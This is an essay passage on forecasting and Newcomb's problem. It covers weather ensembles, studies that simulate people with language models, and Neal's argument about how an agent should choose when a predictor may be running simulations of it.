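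To find these states, ECMWF adds random noise to its measurements, in line with their usual errors, and works out the atmospheric state each noisy set implies. This method doesn't yet capture all the uncertainty, so ECMWF also adds the disturbances that it calculates will grow fastest over the next 48 hours. The model has about a billion variables, so 50 purely random disturbances could easily miss the combinations that matter. If the runs then stayed close together, forecasters couldn't tell whether the weather was unusually predictable or the disturbances had missed its unstable parts.

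The runs also differ in their physics. No run can simulate every cloud or gust, so the model uses approximate rules for their combined effects. ECMWF randomly varies 27 uncertain elements of these rules. A predictor could likewise vary its rules for how Ruth's neurons behave, as well as the timing of their signals.

### What the mean and the spread predict

The mean of the runs forecasts the weather, and their spread (the standard deviation) forecasts how far off the mean will be. In a well-tuned ensemble, the spread matches the typical error of the mean, as Haiden, Janousek and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (2025). ECMWF can use the spread this way only because it has compared spread with error over many past forecasts and tuned the ensemble accordingly.

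To see how much averaging can gain, suppose the real weather behaves like one more run, drawn from the same distribution as the others, with variance s². A single run's error is the difference between two such draws, so its expected square is 2s². For the mean of n runs, the expected squared error is

s²(1 + 1/n).

The root mean squared error is 28.6 percent smaller with 50 runs than with one, and would be 29.3 percent smaller with an unlimited number. The remaining error comes from the real weather's departure from the mean, which adding runs cannot reduce. In the formula for the error of an average, this case has no bias and an error correlation of 0.5.

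ECMWF's unperturbed run is harder to beat than a typical run, because it starts from the best estimate. Haiden and colleagues compare forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, about half its value at sea level. The ensemble mean scores better than the unperturbed run, and single forecasts from two machine-learning models score between the two. Machine-learning forecasts stay as accurate as the unperturbed run for about eight hours longer, which suggests that the ensemble mean's lead is more than eight hours.

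Part of that lead comes from smoothing. If half the runs put a storm over Dublin and half put it over London, the mean shows a weak storm over both cities, which no run predicted. The mean has a smaller average error than a typical run, but someone who wants to know whether London will have a storm needs to know what share of the runs put one there.

A better model can improve a forecast when more runs would not. In July 2025 ECMWF put a machine-learning ensemble into operation. In its first two months it forecast temperature substantially better than the physics-based ensemble, although both have 51 runs.

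### When the runs agree too much

An ensemble is under-dispersed if its runs agree more closely than their accuracy justifies. If the spread in temperature is 1°C but the mean is typically off by 1.5°C, anyone who reads probabilities from the runs will be too confident. Haiden and colleagues find a very good match between spread and error for the 500 hPa height in the northern winter. But the ensemble is under-dispersed for temperature at 850 hPa, nearer the ground, and the gap between spread and error there has grown.

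An ensemble could have the right spread on average without having more spread on days that are harder to forecast. Haiden and colleagues therefore sort forecasts by spread and check whether those with more spread had larger errors. One day ahead, the spread is only a moderately good guide to the error, but by day six it is generally a good one.

Representing more of the uncertainty in the runs can correct under-dispersion. In November 2024 ECMWF adopted its current method of varying the physics, which increased the spread near the ground. This helped improve the ensemble's score for northern winter winds by 12 percent one day ahead and 6 percent ten days ahead, although other changes to the model contributed. The increased spread also made some runs rather extreme, and ECMWF will probably reduce it again.

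Forecasters can also correct the results afterwards. ECMWF runs its current model on dates from the past 20 years to learn how the model's typical weather differs from real weather. But Roberts and Leutbecher (2024), in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, show that two common ways of removing a model's bias make forecasts and observations statistically inconsistent, even when the ensemble is perfectly reliable. A centre that relied on these methods could correct a fault that its ensemble didn't have.

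Announcing a 70 percent chance of rain doesn't change the chance of rain, so ECMWF never has to look for a fixed point. Its record shows that a well-tuned set of simulations can give useful probabilities when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

### Predicting one person's answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 US adults individually. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, and the person then answered surveys and played five economic games with real stakes. The researchers gave a language model the person's interview and survey answers, except the one it had to forecast, and told it to imitate that person. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again.

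The first version of the study reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as Peng, Gui and colleagues note in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). Relative accuracy is the simulations' accuracy divided by how often people repeated their own answers. In the revised paper, which uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations match 72.8 percent of people's answers and people match 79.5 percent of their own, so the relative accuracy is 92 percent. But giving everyone the sample's most common answer would match 59.3 percent, a relative accuracy of 75 percent.

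A forecast can be right about a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Asking a person again is like running a single perfect simulation of them, and always forecasting their more likely answer is more accurate. If someone says yes with probability 0.88, independently each time, two of their answers will match about 79 percent of the time, but a forecast of yes will be right 88 percent of the time.

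Peng and colleagues gave a harder test to digital twins, language models given detailed data about a particular person. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had earlier answered more than 500 questions, and gave each person's twin the same tasks. The 164 outcomes included willingness to share an article and likelihood of applying for a job. Accuracy here means one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale, and even random answers score 0.629 on this measure.

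| Information used | Park: survey answers matched | Park: average error in economic games (0–1 scale) | Peng: accuracy | Peng: correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about the individual | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.28 (average choice) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Detailed personal data | 72.8% | 0.29 | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 | not applicable | not applicable |

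Detailed data improved accuracy by 12 percentage points over demographics alone in Park's survey, but by almost nothing in Peng's studies. One likely reason is that Park's survey questions were closer to the information the model had about each person. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantively with the interviews, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. A decision-tree program with no language model, trained on other participants' responses, matched 72.6 percent of answers.

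The twins were somewhat better at ranking people than at matching their answers. If two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7, twins that answer 3 and 5 put them in the right order but are no more accurate than twins that both answer 3. The average correlation of 0.197 is still low. Setting the model to always give its most likely answer, which is roughly equivalent to taking a majority vote over many runs, raised it only to 0.232. Peng and colleagues also tried several other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the results were no better overall.

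Other tests of individual forecasts are no more encouraging. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) finds that language models usually do worse than simple statistical baselines, and at best tie with them. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) finds that language models generally do better than methods that use only how similar the questions are in meaning, but did no better on one survey when they were given only a fifth of the answers.

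Park's economic games are the closest of these tests to Newcomb's problem, because participants chose between options with real stakes. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, which David Lewis argued is a Newcomb problem. Detailed personal data didn't improve forecasts in these games, and none of the simulations clearly beat a forecast that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated people tended to choose the option that earned the most money more often than the real people did. So there is good evidence that personal data can improve forecasts of someone's attitudes, but not yet that it improves forecasts of their choices when money is at stake.

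### Predicting a group's average

Errors about individuals could still cancel out in a group average, but in Peng's studies they did so only partly. The twins' average differed from the people's by 0.352 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten real people would be about as accurate, although their studies used about 700 twins on average. More twins would hardly have helped, because the twins shared most of the remaining error. In Park's survey, detailed personal data reduced the average difference from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations.

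*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) turns this comparison into a method. It warns that a very large simulated sample can make a biased estimate look precise, and it limits the number of simulated answers to keep the stated margin of error accurate. For a yes-or-no question, that limit is the number of real respondents the model can stand in for. As a rough illustration, if 50 percent of people would say yes and a model's answers are biased by five percentage points, even a million simulated answers are only about as good as 100 real ones.

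Asking a model directly for a group's distribution of answers can work better than simulating individuals one answer at a time. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compares the two methods using a measure where 0 means identical distributions. On the General Social Survey, the direct question scored between 0.011 and 0.023, and single answers scored between 0.056 and 0.090. The model evidently contained information about the group that its simulated answers didn't reproduce.

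With suitable training, group forecasts can be quite close. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a model small enough to run on a laptop. On new questions from survey families it had seen in training, about 4.5 percent of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. The figure was 5.1 percent for a statistical model using demographics and 5.6 percent for a forecast that gave every group the national result.

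In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 US survey experiments to forecast how much each experiment would change a group's average. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 people. It also finds a strong correlation and accuracy similar to pooled human forecasts, but the predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Park's simulations also overestimated effects, by a median factor of 4.9 with detailed personal data and 8.2 with demographics alone.

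A model can also match individual answers about as well as its rivals while being much worse at predicting effects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that the average error on individual answers was only 7 percent higher for three language models than for two trained statistical models, but the language models' estimates of treatment effects could be much less accurate. A researcher who chose a model by how well it matched individual answers could therefore end up with one that predicted experimental effects badly.

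As with weather forecasts, real outcomes can correct some of these errors. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) recommends surveying a random sample of real people, measuring the gap between their answers and the predicted ones, and adjusting the predictions accordingly. The sample is still necessary because the gap can't be measured without it.

### Simulated people who are too alike

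Simulated people usually vary less than real ones. In Peng's studies, the twins' answers had a lower standard deviation than real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those the language model gave without any personal data than to those of the people they represented, so every twin shifted towards the same generic respondent.

The answers from Park's simulations had 70 percent of the standard deviation of real people's answers when the simulations used demographics, and 87 percent when they used detailed personal data. The detailed simulations also matched the person they simulated on 73 percent of answers, compared with the 64 percent on which they matched a generic simulation. This suggests that more detailed data can reduce the pull Peng and colleagues found, at least on familiar survey questions.

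Weather forecasters also call such a lack of variation under-dispersion, but the spread of a weather ensemble represents uncertainty about one outcome rather than differences between people, as it does in a simulated population. Even if the twins varied as much as real people do, their spread would not show how likely any one of them was to change their answer.

A predictor would need that second kind of information to forecast Ruth's choice probability. The survey studies provide little of it, because participants typically answered each question only once or twice. *Beyond Averages* (2026) comes closer, since it samples a model repeatedly under the same conditions in a shopping experiment. The model reproduced people's preferences across conditions reasonably well, but it didn't reproduce the variability in how much they bought or how often they made unusually large or small purchases.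 The experiment compares the model with a group of shoppers, so it can't show whether repeated runs give the right odds for one person. The best evidence that simulations can supply good probabilities for a single event comes from weather forecasting.

### Different models, same mistakes

A predictor could use several language models in the hope that their errors cancel. Most measurements of shared errors come from questions with a known right answer, not from simulated people. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one set of questions had three wrong options each, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same wrong option a third of the time if they picked among them at random. Many pairs agreed much more often, and one closely related pair did so 97 percent of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

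Voting doesn't help much when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the 90.5 percent of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

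In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), researchers averaged the predictions of models they had trained to judge research in eight fields. The best pair beat the best single model in three fields, tied in one and did worse in four. Averaging three models beat the best single model in only two fields, by less than one percentage point, and did seven points worse in sociology.

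When there are only two options, two wrong simulations always give the same answer, so the important quantity is how often they are wrong in the same cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that captures this. Each model answers every question five times, and each run of one model is paired with each run of another. The measure is the share of pairs giving the same wrong answer, out of those in which at least one run is wrong.

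Some apparent correlation between errors comes from how researchers run the test. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Independent answers from one model showed no such groups. They appeared when every question in a run used the same random seed or worked examples, just as simulations run from one brain scan share that scan's errors. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mostly on one small model. Shuffling the options and varying the examples can therefore remove some shared errors with little effort, but not shared misconceptions.

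### People who know about the prediction

None of these tests of simulated respondents examined whether knowing about a forecast would change what a person did. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied that effect without making real predictions. They offered people a version of Newcomb's problem with a guaranteed $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other, and said an AI had already predicted their choice. Depending on the experiment, 41 to 45 percent took only the uncertain box, compared with 15 to 26 percent when the researchers said a random device had filled it.

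The participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy don't fully explain this. In one experiment, their average estimate was about 62 percent. At that accuracy, the conditional expectation with these prizes is $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing, and one-boxing has the higher one only if the accuracy is above two thirds. One-boxers and two-boxers also had similar beliefs about it. A predictor that simulated these people but left out what the researchers had told them about an AI could badly underestimate how many would one-box.

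In another experiment, 201 people played five rounds against a supposed AI that made the same prediction about them in every round, and they saw the result each time. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, mainly because two-boxing became more common over the rounds among the people it always predicted would two-box. Anyone judging the AI by its record could have thought it was getting better at predicting people.

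In an earlier experiment, published in 1992, Shafir and Tversky also told 40 participants that a program had predicted their choice. Neal argues that this was not a genuine Newcomb problem, partly because the participants had no good reason to believe the claim about the program.

*Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020) tested forecasts of people who knew a program was trying to predict them, though its methods were statistical and didn't simulate the person. The participants tried to produce random sequences of two symbols. Later analysis showed that a program could predict the next symbol about 64 percent of the time on average. Telling people how they were doing against the program made no clear difference. A handful of participants produced sequences so close to random that no method could predict them better than a coin flip.

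## What an agent should do when the predictor runs several simulations of it

Naito and Shirado's participants chose differently when they believed an AI had predicted their choice. An agent who knows that the predictor works by simulation also has to consider that it may itself be one of the simulations.

### One accurate simulation

Suppose the predictor runs one accurate simulation of a person's deliberation and fills the opaque box according to the result. The simulated person also faces two boxes and hears that the predictor has already filled them, which is false because the predictor is waiting for them to choose. If the simulated person is conscious and has the same thoughts as the original, neither can tell from those thoughts which one they are.

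Neal argues that even causal decision theory then recommends one-boxing. What the choice would cause depends on who is choosing:

- If the agent is the original, the predictor has already filled or not filled the opaque box, and one-boxing costs $1,000.
- If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box.

If the agent thinks the two cases equally likely, and wants the original to get the money in both, the expected gain from one-boxing is

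½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Unlike this calculation, the evidential one depends on the predictor's accuracy, R. One-boxing gains $999,000 × R, because it is also evidence that the other version of the agent one-boxes. When R is 0.5, one-boxing provides no such evidence, and the gain is again $499,500. When R is close to 1, the gain is nearly $999,000, the combined effect of both versions one-boxing. The gain is positive for any R above zero, so the usual 0.5005 threshold doesn't apply.

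Since the two theories agree here, the case can't show which of them is right. But Neal thinks it weakens one argument for the evidential theory, which is that many people feel one-boxing must be correct when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only a simulation could be that accurate, one-boxing is also correct under the causal theory.

The idea is older than Neal's 2026 paper. Neal gave a short version in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), where he mentioned that the philosophy journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on it twenty years earlier. Aaronson independently proposed the same solution in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, for a predictor that had played hundreds of times without a mistake.

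Nozick defended two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would certainly advise taking both. Neal replied in 2006 that the agent may be in a simulation that leaves the friend out, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise one-boxing. The second claim seems right only if the friend can't tell whether he is simulated too. A friend who knew he was looking into the real boxes would still advise taking both.

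Another objection is that a causal decision theorist can't allow a choice to affect an earlier prediction. A reader raised it against *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post by a mathematics student who had arrived at the argument independently. The student and Neal both replied that no choice in the argument affects the past. The simulated person chooses, then the predictor fills the box, and the original chooses last. Neal compared the agent to someone who knows they are descended from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

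### How much the argument assumes

The odds don't have to be equal. If c is the agent's probability of being the simulation, one-boxing gains

1,000,000c − 1,000(1 − c) dollars,

which is positive when c is above 1/1,001. FQXi's *Outside the Box*, an article from an institute that funds research on the foundations of physics, says that the agent should always assume it is the simulation. A chance of one in a thousand is enough.

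Because the threshold is so low, the argument also applies to a case that Neal sets aside, in which the agent only suspects that the predictor uses simulation. A causal decision theorist with the usual concern for the original would two-box only if they were more than 99.9 percent sure of being the original. People today can probably be that sure, because the technology for simulating their thoughts is very far off and a predictor would have to rely on statistics.

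Neal also leaves out the possibility that there is no original and no money, though he thinks anyone who knew that their thoughts could be simulated would in reality take it seriously. It shouldn't affect the choice, since neither option would then pay anything.

The student who wrote the post admitted that concern for the original might be the argument's weak point. A simulated person will probably stop existing soon after choosing, and can't spend the money. If simulated people don't care about their originals, the agent should choose as though it were the original, and the usual dispute between the two theories returns.

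Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the simulated person thinks almost exactly like the original and never knows that they aren't the original. He also doubts that it is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about themselves, and not about people who closely resemble them, would have no reason to care about their own future self. In 2006 he gave a simpler case, in which the agent had always meant to give the money to charity, so whoever is choosing, the original or a simulation, wants the charity to get it.

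The simulated agent's concern for the original can also be very weak. At equal odds, one-boxing is better if a simulated agent values a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent of its own money. But this concern would have to outweigh the simulated agent's other aims. Readers of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated person would find in the box, and whether the predictor would end the simulation. If refusing to choose kept the simulation running, an agent that mainly wanted to survive might refuse.

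The remaining assumption is functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a conscious person is conscious. If functionalism is false and the simulation has no experiences, a conscious agent can infer that it is the original. Neal thinks it should then two-box, as it should with a predictor that uses statistics. But the simulation would go through the same steps, falsely conclude that it was the conscious original, and two-box as well, so the predictor would leave the box empty. A causal decision theorist can accept this, because the original still can't change what is in the box. However, people who reason this way will nearly always leave with $1,000.

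An agent who doubts functionalism but does not rule it out should still one-box. Suppose it gives functionalism a 10 percent chance of being true, and so gives itself a 5 percent chance of being the simulation. Its expected gain from one-boxing is then $50,000 − $950 = $49,050.

The predictor must also run a simulation. A reader of Aaronson's post objected that predicting someone may not require emulating them completely. The mathematics student argued that it does, because an agent could base its choice on any internal process that the predictor failed to simulate. This is plausible for a person who might do such a thing, but it doesn't hold for an agent known to follow a one-line rule. A predictor can derive that agent's choice without running anything that could wonder whether it was the original.

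A simulation could also be detailed enough to be conscious but contain flaws that the simulated agent could notice. Neal points out that the agent should then one-box if it finds such flaws and two-box if it doesn't. The simulation would one-box, so the predictor would wrongly expect the original to do the same, and the original would collect $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

Functional decision theory might give better results than the causal theory in the opposite case, when a simulation is accurate but not conscious. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed it, say that an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure, taking into account that the same procedure may also run elsewhere. Neal considers the theory superfluous when the simulation is conscious, because the causal theory already recommends one-boxing. He finds it hard to say whether a simulation could be accurate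 enough for the theories to differ without being conscious.

### Three simulations and a majority vote

Neal next supposes that the predictor runs three simulations and predicts whatever the majority does. He analyses only differences in choice that come from deliberate randomising, though simulated people could also choose differently because one of them gets distracted. The original and all three simulations one-box with the same probability, p, and the agent knows how the predictor works.

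Each simulation needs its own random draw. One of Neal's examples of mental randomising is to one-box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number, which few people know without working it out. This wouldn't help here, because accurate simulations would all remember the same phone number and make the same choice. A quantum coin would work if the predictor gave each simulated coin its own random result.

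The majority one-boxes if exactly two simulations do, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The original gets the million with probability q, and the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − p. The expected payoff is therefore

u = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p).

Since q simplifies to 3p² − 2p³, its slope is 6p(1 − p). The payoff is highest where its own slope is zero:

6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000 = 0

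p(1 − p) = 1/6,000

p = ½ + ½√(1 − 4/6,000) ≈ 0.99983.

(The equation's other solution is close to zero, where the payoff is lowest.)

The agent should therefore two-box about once in 6,000 times. This earns an average of 17 cents from the clear box and loses an average of only about 8 cents from the opaque box, because a single simulation that two-boxes is outvoted, and two rarely two-box together. The expected payoff is $1,000,000.08, which is 8 cents more than the agent would get by always one-boxing. With one simulation there is no such gain, because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty every time the simulation two-boxes.

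Neal concedes that eight cents may seem underwhelming. But he thinks it refutes the idea, behind some arguments for one-boxing, that the original and the simulations are one person who must always make the same choice. The agent does slightly better here because the original and the simulations can choose differently.

### Why the agent itself would choose the same probability

So far the calculation takes the view of an outsider who sets p for everyone. The agent sees only its own choice, and has a one in four chance of being the original and a three in four chance of being a simulation. As a simulation, it affects the forecast only if the other two split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from one-boxing is

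−¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 dollars.

An agent will follow its coin only if it has no preference between the two results, so its expected net gain from one-boxing must be zero, which again gives p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. At that point, the expected cost and benefit of one-boxing are both $250. The two calculations agree because a small change in p affects the original and all three simulations, and the agent is equally likely to be any of the four. Its expected net gain is therefore exactly a quarter of the slope that the outsider finds.

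Neal adds that this p is stable. If they all one-boxed slightly more often, the other two simulations would split less often, so two-boxing would become better and the agent would lower p again. Always one-boxing is not stable for a causal decision theorist, because if the others are certain to one-box, a single simulation can't change the majority, and two-boxing has an expected gain of $250.

But the same reasoning also supports always two-boxing. If the others are certain to two-box, a single simulation can't change the majority either, so two-boxing is again better by $250. A causal decision theorist who starts out expecting the others to two-box will go on expecting it, and the original will get $1,000. An agent who treats its own p as evidence of what the others will do avoids this outcome, because it compares what happens when everyone uses each p. In a related problem with two stable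 solutions, Neal follows the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in choosing the one with the higher expected payoff. That works here too, but it adds a rule to the causal theory's usual advice.

### Five simulations, or a thousand

Neal's analysis stops at three simulations. The following extension to any odd number n is not his, but it uses the same method. Write m for (n − 1)/2, and C(n − 1, m) for the number of ways to pick m things out of n − 1. One simulation decides the majority only if the others split evenly, with m on each side. This has probability C(n − 1, m)·[p(1 − p)]ᵐ. Any of the n simulations can be the deciding one, so the slope of q is n times as large. The best p is where a million times this slope equals the $1,000 in the clear box:

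n·C(n − 1, m)·[p(1 − p)]ᵐ = 0.001,

taking the solution above one half. For n = 3, this is Neal's equation. For n = 5, it becomes 30[p(1 − p)]² = 0.001, so p(1 − p) is about 0.0058 and p is about 0.994.

| Simulations | Best p | Expected gain over always one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 0.9998 | $0.08 |
| 5 | 0.994 | $3.87 |
| 11 | 0.946 | $45 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $287 |
| 1,001 | 0.571 | $426 |

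As n grows, the best p approaches one half. By the reasoning of the jury theorem, even a slight lean towards one-boxing makes it almost certain that most of the simulations will one-box. The agent can therefore be nearly sure of getting the million and still take the extra $1,000 almost half the time, so its expected payoff approaches $1,000,500.

The predictor forecasts one-boxing almost every time, so its accuracy on the actual choice is just below p. That accuracy falls from 99.98 percent with three simulations to 57 percent with 1,001, and approaches one half as the number of simulations grows. It falls because the extra simulations give the agent a reason to be less predictable. The predictor isn't using them badly, since its accuracy cannot exceed p.

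An agent that has settled on p = 0.703 when the predictor runs 101 simulations can be practically certain that the original's box is full. If its coin then comes up "one box", it may be tempted to ignore the coin and take both. Its only reason to follow the coin is that it is probably a simulation, and if it knew it was the original, it would take both boxes every time.

The strategy is also risky if the simulations are biased. Suppose an agent facing 1,001 simulations one-boxes with probability 0.571, but the simulated versions do so with probability 0.521 because of an error in the model. The chance that the majority two-boxes rises from about 3 in a million to about 9 percent. This costs the agent about $94,000 on average, compared with an expected gain of $426 if the simulations were accurate. An agent unsure of the predictor's model should one-box with a probability much closer to 1.

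### Rules that discourage randomising

In Nozick's original problem, this kind of strategy fails because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it forecasts that the agent will choose at random. An agent who randomises can then get at most the $1,000 in the clear box. With a 1 in 6,000 chance of two-boxing, the agent would get an average of 17 cents instead of a million dollars, so an agent who wants the million has to one-box every time.

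Neal calls the restriction unmotivated, since random choice is an ordinary strategy in many games. He compares it to refusing the million to anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. It is also hard to say what counts as randomising. In one of his variants of the problem, each option looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it, so an agent who follows causal decision theory keeps switching until time runs out. The final choice is effectively random, although the agent never decided to randomise.

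The predictor would also have to detect the randomising, which may not be possible from the votes alone. At p = 0.99983, all three simulations one-box 99.95 percent of the time. The predictor could look for a coin toss in the simulated deliberation, or fill the box only when the vote is unanimous. Under the unanimous rule, the expected payoff from three simulations is 1,000,000p³ + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so the agent has no incentive to randomise. But a committed one-boxer would then find the box empty whenever even one simulation wrongly two-boxed. If each run has a 1 percent chance of error, all 101 runs of such an agent will agree only 36 percent of the time.

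Neal describes a milder rule of Aaronson's. If the predictor forecasts that the agent will one-box with probability p, it fills the box with probability p. The expected payoff is then

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p dollars.

Each percentage point added to the probability of two-boxing now costs the agent $9,990, so the agent gains nothing by two-boxing sometimes while still one-boxing in most simulations. According to Neal, the original dispute also remains under this rule, because the evidential theory recommends p = 1 and the causal theory recommends p = 0.

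The causal theory's advice is different if the agent may be a simulation. A predictor can apply Aaronson's rule without calculating p by running n simulations and copying the choice of one at random. Each simulation then has a 1/n chance of deciding what goes in the box. Allowing for the chance that the agent is the original, one-boxing has an expected gain over two-boxing of 999,000/(n + 1) dollars, or $249,750 with three simulations. This gain doesn't depend on what the others do, so always two-boxing is no longer stable, and the causal and evidential theories both recommend one-boxing every time.

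Copying one simulation at random, instead of following the majority, makes the predictor less accurate about people who vary without meaning to. Its accuracy on Ruth's choice, for example, would fall from 70 to 58 percent. For someone who one-boxes half the time, the accuracy would be 50 percent. Neal mentions the alternative of counting a forecast of one-boxing as correct whenever p is at least one half. That would improve the predictor's record, but a predictor that followed the majority would still give the agent the same reason to randomise.
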